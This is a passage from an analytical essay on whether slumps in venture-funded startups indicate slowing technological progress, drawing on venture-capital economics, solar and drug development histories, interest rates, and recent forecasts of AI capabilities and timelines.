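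Naam's comparison is a strong reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because four months is a short period and staff may give better models messier tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, output per worker depends on real work, so companies' internal data may be the better predictor of productivity.

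#### Pretraining loss

Another measure is a model's loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed it as a common measure for AI companies.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the 13 models in that record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the usual choice, the first rate raises the average probability of the correct next token (a word or part of one) by about 2% a year, and the second by about 17%.

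The earlier, nearly flat period is the most useful for premise 3. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. In an example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

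One source of improvement stalled while another took over, much as in the example of successive S-curves, and then the first resumed. Someone who looked only at pretraining loss in late 2025 could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that it was close to its limit.

The acceleration may not last. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline is a one-time catch-up and should slow once the backlog is gone. This explanation fits the timing well. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

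Two indexes of overall capability did not depart from their trends when OpenAI's loss did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this difference, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs. In response to OpenAI's loss curve, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's, which is also falling, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

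The research group Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth fitted a single straight trend, but that test gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers hadn't trained them for. More recently, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the group's capability index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. None of these measures shows AI levelling off, although they differ in how much acceleration they show.

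#### Computing power

The clearest slowdown is in chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

The growth rate has been fairly steady since 2024. In a logistic curve, it would keep falling after the bend, which is what that drop looks like. The 2023 surge is a misleading starting point because it followed the release of ChatGPT, when companies suddenly wanted far more chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is also still very fast.

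The answer here also depends on which quantity one counts. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better suited to running agents, so growth in useful capacity can accelerate even when growth in chip sales doesn't.

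AI also fits the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. AI companies have kept up their progress while using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, as chipmakers once kept up theirs by hiring ever more researchers. Progress can therefore stay rapid even as each improvement takes more resources. But unless chips become cheaper just as fast, computing power can't grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely, because spending on it would eventually exceed the size of the economy. AI progress could then slow for lack of money well before it reached any technical limit, unless better methods, some of them perhaps found by AI, compensated for the slower growth in computing power.

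## How far technological progress depends on venture-funded startups

A funding shortage slows a technology only if the people who lose funding were the ones improving it. Premise 4 is that venture-funded startups play this role. In the strong version of the premise, startups produce much of technological progress, while in the weak version their activity is only correlated with it. Economists have good evidence that venture capital increases innovation, but it is much harder to show that technology as a whole would stall without it.

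### Separating the money from the ideas

Patents and venture investment tend to rise together, but this could happen even if the investment had no effect on patenting. When a field such as genetic engineering opens up, inventors have more to patent and investors have more reason to invest.

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, avoided this problem by using a change in American pension rules. Federal law required pension managers to invest as a "prudent man" would, and most avoided venture funds because a risky startup might count as imprudent. In 1979 the Labor Department clarified that they could hold some risky investments in a diversified portfolio. Pension investment in venture funds then rose sharply, for a reason that had little to do with what inventors were working on.

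Many other things changed around 1979, so Kortum and Lerner compared industries that already relied on venture capital before the rule changed with industries that hardly used it. If venture money causes innovation, patenting should have risen most in the industries that relied on it most. They found this pattern in three decades of data from 20 industries.

Researchers estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as much patenting as a dollar of corporate research, according to a summary by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organization. Venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate research spending between 1983 and 1992, but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. These results are consistent, because for every $100 of corporate research there was about $3 of venture capital, which produced as much patenting as $9 of corporate research, or about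 8% of the combined $109.

The method works only if industries with close ties to venture funds had no other reason to take off in the 1980s. That is debatable, because those industries included computers, and the personal computer was spreading at the time. Kortum and Lerner allowed for changes in corporate research spending, which should also rise when opportunities improve, but this probably doesn't remove the problem completely. They had stronger evidence against the worry that startups file weak patents to impress investors, since other inventors cited venture-backed firms' patents more often and the firms went to court over them more often.

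Xuelai Li (2025) used the same pension reform to study more than 450,000 American scientists. Those with "intangible" specialties were more likely to benefit from venture capital, presumably because banks can't take ideas as collateral. After the reform, they founded 6% more businesses relative to scientists with tangible specialties, mostly in counties with venture investors. The increase was as high as 26% among groups such as scientists named on patents. Venture capital therefore seems to have led some employees to start businesses, although most of the businesses these scientists founded would have existed without it.

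Applying Kortum and Lerner's multiple of three to the present would be a mistake. In 2022, US venture investment was $237 billion, about a third of the roughly $690 billion that American businesses spent on research and development. If each venture dollar still produced as much innovation as three research dollars, startups would account for about half of all industrial innovation. That seems too high, since much of today's venture money pays for advertising, sales staff and rented computers. The true share is probably above 8%.

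### The companies that venture capital left behind

In *The Economic Impact of Venture Capital* (2021), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied listed companies that had once raised venture money. These companies accounted for 41% of the value of the US stock market and 62% of listed companies' research spending. Among companies founded in the previous fifty years, their share of research spending was more than 92%.

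Gornall and Strebulaev also compared the United States with other large developed countries. The US did not produce top companies at a higher rate than the others before the pension reforms of the 1970s, but it produced twice as many afterwards. They infer that about three quarters of the largest venture-backed companies would not exist, or would be much smaller, without an active venture industry. This comparison is weaker evidence than one between industries in a single country, because the US also had unusually strong universities and a huge home market for software.

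The 62% includes all research spending by companies that once raised venture money, not just the research that venture funds pay for. Apple raised venture money in 1978 and went public in 1980, so everything it spends on research today counts. If every venture fund closed tomorrow, Apple could still fund its research. The damage would come decades later, because some companies would never have been started. The figure also overstates how much some companies depended on venture money. Microsoft was already profitable when it sold about 5% of its shares to a venture firm for $1 million in 1981, and it wanted advice more than money.

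### What growth models add

Economists estimate how much the whole economy would lose with less venture capital, or none, by building a model of the economy, choosing values that reproduce known facts, and then weakening or removing venture capital in the model. *Synergizing Ventures* (Akcigit, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2019) begins with Census records of American employers from 1980 to 2012. Venture-backed startups were more likely than similar companies to become very large and to produce highly cited patents, especially if their investors were experienced.

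In one economic model, talented founders look for a venture capitalist, who supplies advice as well as money. Venture capitalists are scarce, so some good founders have to settle for a bank, which offers little advice. A founder with a venture capitalist gets more money for research and has a better chance of success. The model's growth rate falls from 1.80% to 1.30% a year if venture capital is no more effective than bank finance. Over thirty years, the economy would then grow by 47% instead of 71%.

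*Financing Ventures* (Greenwood, Han and Sanchez, 2021) models the funding rounds in which investors test a startup and stop funding bad projects. In the model in *Technifying Ventures* (Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2025), founders choose both how to raise money and whether to use advanced technologies such as robots and AI. The table gives the main thought experiments from the three models.

| Model | Imagined change | Result |
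|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | Venture capital works no better than bank finance | Growth falls from 1.80% to 1.30% a year |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Venture capitalists always find the most promising startups | Growth rises from 1.80% to 1.96% a year |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Venture-funded startups pay the same tax rate as other startups | Growth falls from 1.80% to 1.48% a year |
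| Greenwood and colleagues | The US taxes venture-funded startups at the German rate | Growth falls from 1.78% to 1.62% a year |
| Ando and colleagues | Venture capital disappears | Output falls by 4.4% |
| Ando and colleagues | Advanced technology disappears | Output falls by 12.9% |

These are large effects for an industry that supplied about 2% of US investment in 2015, but they depend heavily on what the models leave out. Greenwood and colleagues assume that bank-financed companies are not "the engines of innovation", citing survey evidence that only about 10% of new businesses plan to develop their own technology and only 2.7% have a patent, or have applied for one, by their fourth year. This evidence describes restaurants and plumbing firms well, but it doesn't cover old industrial companies with their own laboratories. A model with this assumption can't show other companies taking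 over the work that startups stop doing.

In the model by Ando and colleagues, which allows for more substitution, the share of startups that use advanced technology rises by 4.5% when venture capital disappears. Companies that would have used ordinary technology and venture money switch to advanced technology and bank loans to stay profitable. Output still falls, because these companies lose the investors' help and many are poorly suited to the technology they adopt. Startups can therefore do worse while the use of advanced technology spreads, although the model covers only the adoption of existing technologies, not the invention of new ones.

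The 4.4% is also a one-time loss, whereas the loss from a lower growth rate grows every year. With growth at 1.30% instead of 1.80%, the economy would be 4.4% smaller after about nine years and would keep falling behind. Which kind of loss is more realistic depends on whether venture-funded startups advance the technological frontier or mainly help companies use existing technology. The three models can't settle this, and they aren't independent of one another, since Jeremy Greenwood is an author of all of them.

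### What venture capital doesn't fund

*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) describes the limits of venture capital. Very few companies receive it, and it suits only the narrow range of technologies that investors can test cheaply and profit from before a fund ends. A small group of people also chooses which technologies to fund, because about fifty venture firms raised half the money that US funds collected between 2014 and 2018.

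Other organizations pay for much of the rest. According to the National Science Foundation, the federal government funded about 18% of US research and development in 2022 and about 40% of basic research. Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues found in a 2018 study that research funded by the National Institutes of Health had contributed to all 210 new drugs approved in the US between 2010 and 2016. Large companies have also made inventions on which whole industries depend. For example, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947.

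Google is an example of public funding followed by venture funding. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed their search method at Stanford, in a digital libraries project that the National Science Foundation helped fund. Sequoia invested after the method worked. Without venture money, Google might have stayed small or become a feature of Yahoo, but a fall in venture funding in 1996 would not have stopped the research.

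### Clean energy after the venture bust

Clean energy is a strong test of premise 4 because venture investors pulled back from it at a known time and its later progress is easy to measure. Clean Energy Trust, a group that funds clean-energy startups, reports that venture firms put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into those of more than 100 companies in 2008. After that, they funded barely 25 new companies a year.

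Venture firms left clean energy because returns were poor. They spent over $25 billion on clean-energy startups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017). E&E News' *Venture capital 'broken' for clean energy* reports that more than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return even the original investment. Companies that developed new materials, chemistries or manufacturing processes accounted for much of the losses.

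Solar power became much cheaper and more widespread in the same period. According to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, a summary of figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar plants cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. That implies a 2010 cost of about $400 and an average decline of 14% a year. The world's solar capacity grew 28% a year, from about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2011 to about 1,860 at the end of 2024.

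Venture funding was a misleading measure of solar progress in 2012, because funding was falling while the technology improved. Some startups failed because of that progress. Solyndra made tube-shaped panels without silicon, which was very expensive when the company raised its money. The price of ordinary silicon panels then fell by well over half in about three years, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Solyndra and another startup, Nanosolar, couldn't match the scale of the silicon manufacturers, who used methods that the chip industry had already perfected.

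#### Who made solar power cheap

Most of the progress in solar power came from governments, universities and large manufacturers. From 2000, a German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, which gave manufacturers a large market while solar was still expensive. Publicly funded researchers at the University of New South Wales in Australia developed the cell design that later became standard. Chinese companies built huge factories, often with loans from state banks, and SolarQuarter (2026) attributes much of the fall in costs to this expansion.

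The solar industry did include startups. Suntech, one of the early Chinese manufacturers, was a young company that raised private money before it listed in New York in 2005. But the industry could keep improving without a steady supply of new venture-funded companies, as long as it had customers, cheap loans and manufacturers that could learn from making the same product in ever larger numbers.

That kind of progress can also slow down. The average cost of solar electricity didn't fall in 2025, and the agency expects slower declines in the next decade. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that investment in clean-technology factories has roughly halved since its 2023 peak. The loss of venture capital is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because it happened more than ten years earlier. Meanwhile, the installed cost of large four-hour battery systems continued to fall, dropping by close to 30%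 in 2025. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that solar panels and batteries in very sunny places can now supply power around the clock for $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, down from more than $100 in 2020.

#### Why investors lost money

Gaddy and colleagues' explanation, as their paper's title suggests, is that venture capital was the wrong model for energy. Matthias van den Heuvel and David Popp tested this kind of explanation with data on 150,000 US startups founded between 2000 and 2020. In *The role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, they found no clear evidence that high capital needs or long development times were to blame. They point instead to weak demand and the small chance of an enormous success.

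Their account makes sense for electricity, because a household can't tell whether its power came from a new solar panel or an old coal plant. An inventor who finds a slightly cheaper way to generate power can charge only the market price. Rivals soon push that price down, which could make solar both a bad investment and a great success.

Solar is still a limited test, because the winning panels used a decades-old design and other energy technologies may have suffered when venture investors left. Gaddy and colleagues warn that the world can't deal with climate change at a reasonable cost without new energy technologies. Nobody can observe the geothermal or battery companies that would have raised a first round in 2013 if those investors had stayed. The solar case is strong evidence against using startups as a general gauge of progress, but weaker evidence that startups are unnecessary for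 inventing something entirely new.

### Drug development and the opposite mismatch

In drug development, investors kept putting in money while each research dollar produced fewer new drugs. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Genentech, the first famous biotechnology startup, raised venture money in 1976, and venture funding for the field grew greatly in the following decades. At that average rate of decline, the number of drugs approved per dollar still fell about 14-fold between 1976 and 2010.

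The decline began long before biotechnology startups existed, so they can't have caused all of it. Scannell and colleagues suggest that new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones and that regulators have become more cautious. Investors can still make money under those conditions, because a patent lets the owner of one successful drug charge a high price for years. Solar manufacturers lacked that protection. Drug approvals have recovered since about 2010, but someone who judged progress by venture funding would have missed both the long decline and its causes.

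### Frontier AI

AI seems to provide more support for premise 4. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began with outside money and no products, develop some of the most capable models.

But even here the startups relied on research done elsewhere and on money from sources other than venture funds. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and much of its later money came from Microsoft. Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic. The Chinese company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early models.

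Startups probably sped up progress. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but didn't release one to the public until 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Established companies often hesitate to release products that could damage their main business, a concern that well-funded startups don't share. Google would presumably have released a chatbot eventually, but the investment race that ChatGPT set off might have begun years later.

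#### If the money stopped

AI depends on funding more directly than solar power or search did, because money buys the computing power that improves the models. Anthropic's spending commitments equal roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Unless its revenue keeps growing very quickly, it will need a lot of money from investors or lenders.

A simplified example shows how a freeze in spending could slow AI progress. Suppose AI companies triple their computing power every year, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If budgets stop growing, but chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year and methods keep improving at the same rate, it grows 4.2-fold. If every tenfold increase improves the models by the same amount, progress slows by roughly a third.

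The real slowdown could be larger, since researchers need computing power to find better methods, or smaller, if AI reduces the resources needed to find them. Either way, a stop in funding would slow progress within a year or two, much sooner than the loss of future companies like Apple would.

However, this result covers all spending on AI, and venture funds supply only part of it. Google can pay for its models from advertising profits. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, can now sell shares to the public. OpenAI is the most prominent American developer that still relies on private investors. If those investors refused to fund it, its rivals would probably take on some of its researchers and computing contracts, so the field would lose less than OpenAI would. A fall in share prices or a closed bond market would be more dangerous, because it could hurt all of these companies at once.

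The number of startups has little effect on the leading AI models, because a few companies receive much of the venture money. If a thousand smaller startups had failed to raise their first round, customers would have had fewer products to choose from, but the training of the largest models would hardly have changed.

Premise 4 is hard to combine with premise 1. The best evidence of a startup slowdown concerns the years before 2021 and the many companies outside the megadeals, and progress in AI depends only loosely on those companies. It depends closely on a handful of very large companies, whose funding has been growing at record speed.

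## What a startup slowdown should change in forecasts of transformative technology

Even if technology depends only loosely on startups, a slump in venture funding could be a warning that progress is slowing. The more often funding slumps while technology is advancing normally, the less a slump should change a forecast.

### How strong the evidence is

Forecasters can measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. They then multiply the odds of the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

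Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that technological progress is near its limits, and startup funding then slumps at some point in the next decade. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) If progress is near its limits, a slump in that decade might have a 99% chance of happening. But investment cycles cause slumps anyway, so it might have a 90% chance even if the limits are far away. The slump is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if progress is near its limits, and the forecaster's estimate rises from 10% to about 11%.

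A slump in one particular year is more informative because it is less likely to happen without limits. If it has an 80% chance given limits and a 30% chance without them, the ratio is about 2.7 and the estimate rises to about 23%. The 30% is close to the historical rate, since US venture funding fell sharply in roughly six of the 25 years to 2025. The 80% is much more of a guess, because nobody has observed venture capital in an economy that had run out of technological progress.

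The rise to 23% is justified only if the forecaster chose the year in advance. If an essayist looks back over a decade, finds one bad year and writes about it, that year justifies a rise of about one percentage point.

The forecaster also cannot treat each year of a long slump as independent evidence, because slumps tend to last several years whatever their cause. Three independent slump years would raise the estimate to 68%. But if one bad year follows another 85% of the time given limits and 65% of the time without them, the second and third years each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, and the estimate after three years is about 34%.

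A long slump would be much stronger evidence of limits if it hit every sector while interest rates were low. Interest rates would then be an unlikely cause, and investors' changing tastes would not easily explain a fall in every sector. The dot-com bust lasted for years while interest rates fell to 1%, but biotechnology funding held steady. Suppose an eight-year slump in software, medicine, energy and manufacturing has a 20% chance of happening if progress is reaching limits and a 1% chance otherwise. Seeing one would raise the estimated probability of limits from 10% to 69%. Not seeing one would lower it only to about 8%, because such a slump would be unlikely in either case.

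Suppose a forecaster gives transformative technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is far from its limits and a 5% chance if it is near them. The overall chance starts at 54.5%. It falls to 54% after a slump at some point in the decade, and to 47% after a slump in the chosen year.

### The record of past alarms

If startup slumps were good evidence about technology, we would expect technology to have done badly after earlier alarms about startups.

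*Venture Capital, Withering & Dying* (Tunguz, 2023) quotes the main figures from Amy Cortese's New York Times article of the same name, published on October 21, 2001. That year, 29 venture-backed companies had tried to go public, compared with 252 in 2000. Venture funds had lost an average of 18.2% in the year to June, and those specializing in the internet had lost 27.7%. The article quoted a prediction that the excesses of the boom would take several years to clear, which was about right, since venture investment kept falling until 2003. Tunguz, writing during the next slump, regards both slumps as a natural part of the cycle.

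Two warnings about a startup slowdown in 2016 came while funding was plentiful. Colvin suggested in Fortune that the decline in fast-growing young firms might be contributing to low productivity growth and to overvalued unicorns, though he admitted there was no firm evidence yet. His article went online on March 18, three days after AlphaGo, an AI program from Google's DeepMind, finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol.

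That June, MIT Technology Review's *Why Startups Are Struggling* (2016), by the business writer James Surowiecki, made a more careful argument. Surowiecki accepted Guzman and Stern's finding that people were founding promising startups as often as ever, but worried that fewer of them were becoming large companies. He blamed the growing power of established companies. He wrote that these companies tend to improve existing technologies while startups attempt more radical ones, so he didn't want a few giants to decide the future of technology.

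The essays by Luttig and Thompson followed in 2020. The table compares all of these alarms with what happened next.

| Alarm | What it said | What startups did next | What technology did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, October 2001 | Listings and fund returns had collapsed | Funding fell until 2003, Facebook started in 2004 | Broadband spread, cloud computing and the iPhone arrived by 2007 |
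| Colvin, March 2016 | Startups were rarer and less likely to grow very fast | First financings rose 13% by 2020, deal value doubled | Language models improved rapidly, mRNA vaccines arrived in 2020 |
| MIT Technology Review, June 2016 | Promising startups were failing to become large | Unicorns multiplied, but many struggled to exit | Google published the transformer in 2017, startups built products on it |
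| Luttig and Thompson, 2020 | Internet startups would find growth harder, and challengers to the giants would be rare | Record funding in 2021, a slump, then an AI boom | ChatGPT arrived in 2022, AI abilities grew quickly |

The warnings were more accurate as descriptions of startups than as signs of where technology was heading. Surowiecki's worry still applies to the typical unicorn, and Luttig was right about older kinds of software. None of these writers predicted that technology in general would stop improving, so its later progress doesn't refute them. It does count against readers who inferred a general slowdown in technology from the state of startups.

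#### Judging the alarms from inside a boom

The 2020 essays are easy to judge unfairly in December 2026, after a record year for startups and very fast progress in AI. They looked much better in October 2022, when funding was falling and neither virtual reality nor cryptocurrency had replaced the smartphone. ChatGPT came out a month later, and within a few months the essays looked weaker.

The alarms of 2016 and 2020 also look wrong largely because AI succeeded, so they are closer to one failed prediction than to three. People probably also remember embarrassing alarms better than accurate ones. A fair test would list every sharp fall in venture funding, decide in advance how long to wait, and then measure the technology. Solar power and drug development come closer to such a test than the alarms do because their outcomes don't depend on the AI boom. In both fields, funding and progress moved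 in opposite directions, which suggests a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

### Whether the boom shows that transformative AI is near

If a slump is evidence that progress is near its limits, a year without a slump must be evidence that it isn't. Under the invented numbers, a year without a slump has a 20% chance if progress is near its limits and a 70% chance if it isn't, so such a year would cut the estimated probability of limits from 10% to about 3%. A forecaster using these numbers in 1999 would have lowered the estimate in the same way, which suggests that they overstate how informative venture funding is.

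Heavy investment in AI doesn't show that transformative AI is near. Investors would probably put enormous sums into AI if it were about to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but they would also do so if they expected AI to be a very profitable ordinary business. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. An investor can justify that price by expecting sales to grow several-fold, without expecting AI to transform the whole economy.

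#### Interest rates as a forecast

The best argument for taking market prices seriously is that investors lose money when they are wrong, so prices should combine what many informed people know. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this idea to long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect transformative AI to go well or badly.

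A bond that pays $100 in thirty years, after inflation, will be worth almost nothing to its owner if AI has by then made everyone enormously rich or killed everyone. An investor who sees a 50% chance of either outcome will pay about half the usual price, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to the bond's yearly yield. A 10% chance lowers the price by about 10% and adds only 0.35 points. Yields can move by 0.35 points for ordinary reasons, so low yields can be evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely soon, but they can't easily be used to tell whether investors see a 10% chance or none.

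In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Their academic paper supports the link between rates and growth with data from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth.

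Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, with different effects on interest rates. If growth meant only more of today's goods, each extra dollar would matter less to people as they got richer. But if AI brought new goods, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

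Yields have fallen around good news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, some yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and remained lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

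In the simplest economic model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Another possible explanation is that AI gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions the pessimistic interpretation. In their research, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, faster growth improves the government's finances, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Bond investors seem to take AI seriously, but yields don't show when they expect it to transform the economy.

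Startup valuations are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that fear of extinction should lower share prices, while expected growth could raise or lower them. Faster growth increases future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which reduces what those profits are worth today. A startup's valuation is based on its share price, so expected growth could move it in either direction too.

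#### How booms overshoot

Investors can be right that a technology will be important and still lose money, as happened with the railways and the internet. A boom can therefore be good evidence that a technology will matter without reliably indicating when it will.

Venture investors also have a reason to pay high prices even if they doubt that most AI startups will succeed. A fund that misses the one enormous winner may do worse than a fund that backs it along with several expensive failures. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) warns that the market's reliance on AI raises the risk of a broad correction if growth or returns disappoint. It adds that even if AI succeeds, many investors could lose money because a few companies will earn most of the returns.

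### What forecasters of AI measure instead

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives one of the most detailed current forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

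Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably causes about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. A result that unlikely is strong evidence against the model, as long as the measurement is right.

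They checked this result with several simpler methods. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do gives a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027.

None of these methods counts startups or venture rounds. The closest the group has come is Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's (2026) *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, which used the leading AI company's revenue as one of three ways to estimate when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two used METR's time horizons and the speedup AI gives programmers. According to the update, revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue seems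 a better indicator than funding because it measures what customers pay for today's models, while funding also depends on what investors hope for.

The authors trusted revenue less than the programmers' speedup, partly because revenue also depends on things such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. They still disagreed widely, with median dates for replacing human programmers of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

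#### A sceptical forecast

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report covers only AI research. A model could take over that research and still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields.

He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. In informal polls, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI's researchers said they would sacrifice much less for the latest models, and Tadepalli converts their answers into a speedup of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the speedup over having no AI should be larger.

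His alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In a model he cites, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would speed up overall progress by 24%, even if AI's help to researchers stayed the same. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes a related argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last.

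Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Other experts have also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year.

These forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for replacing human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Changes that large suggest the latest dates could move again, in either direction.

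Recent history gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Forecasters with excellent records on world events underestimated AI most, experts in AI did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, the test covers a period of unusually fast progress, so it has the same weakness as judging startup alarms during a boom. The AI Futures Project's own scenario was too fast for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

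### Venture money as an input

Venture funding deserves more weight as a source of money for computing power than as a sign of progress. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Losing access to such sums could delay better models even if researchers still had plenty of good ideas.

A forecaster can estimate the delay from how much progress slows. In the earlier example of a freeze in AI spending, progress slowed by about a third. A milestone two years away at the old pace would then take about three years, and one ten years away would take about fifteen. These delays are large, but they would shrink if spending recovered, whereas a technological limit would remain however much investors spent.

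The delay matters more if Tadepalli is right that extra computing power caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, because progress would then depend heavily on continued spending. If AI's own contribution to research caused most of it, the company could keep improving its models for longer on the computing power it already has. A funding slowdown should therefore worry people who doubt the 2027 forecasts more than people who believe them.

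The effect of a slump also depends on when it happens. AI companies buy or order most of their chips at least a few months before using them, so a funding crisis in late 2027 could come too late to prevent the development of a superhuman AI researcher that year. It could still considerably delay one that would otherwise arrive in 2030.

The effect on a forecast also depends on which companies lose funding. A drop in first financings would hardly affect AI in the next few years, but it might affect a technology that takes longer to develop, such as a new kind of power plant, in the 2040s. If OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer raise money, a forecast should move its date for transformative AI later, even if small startups were numerous and doing well.
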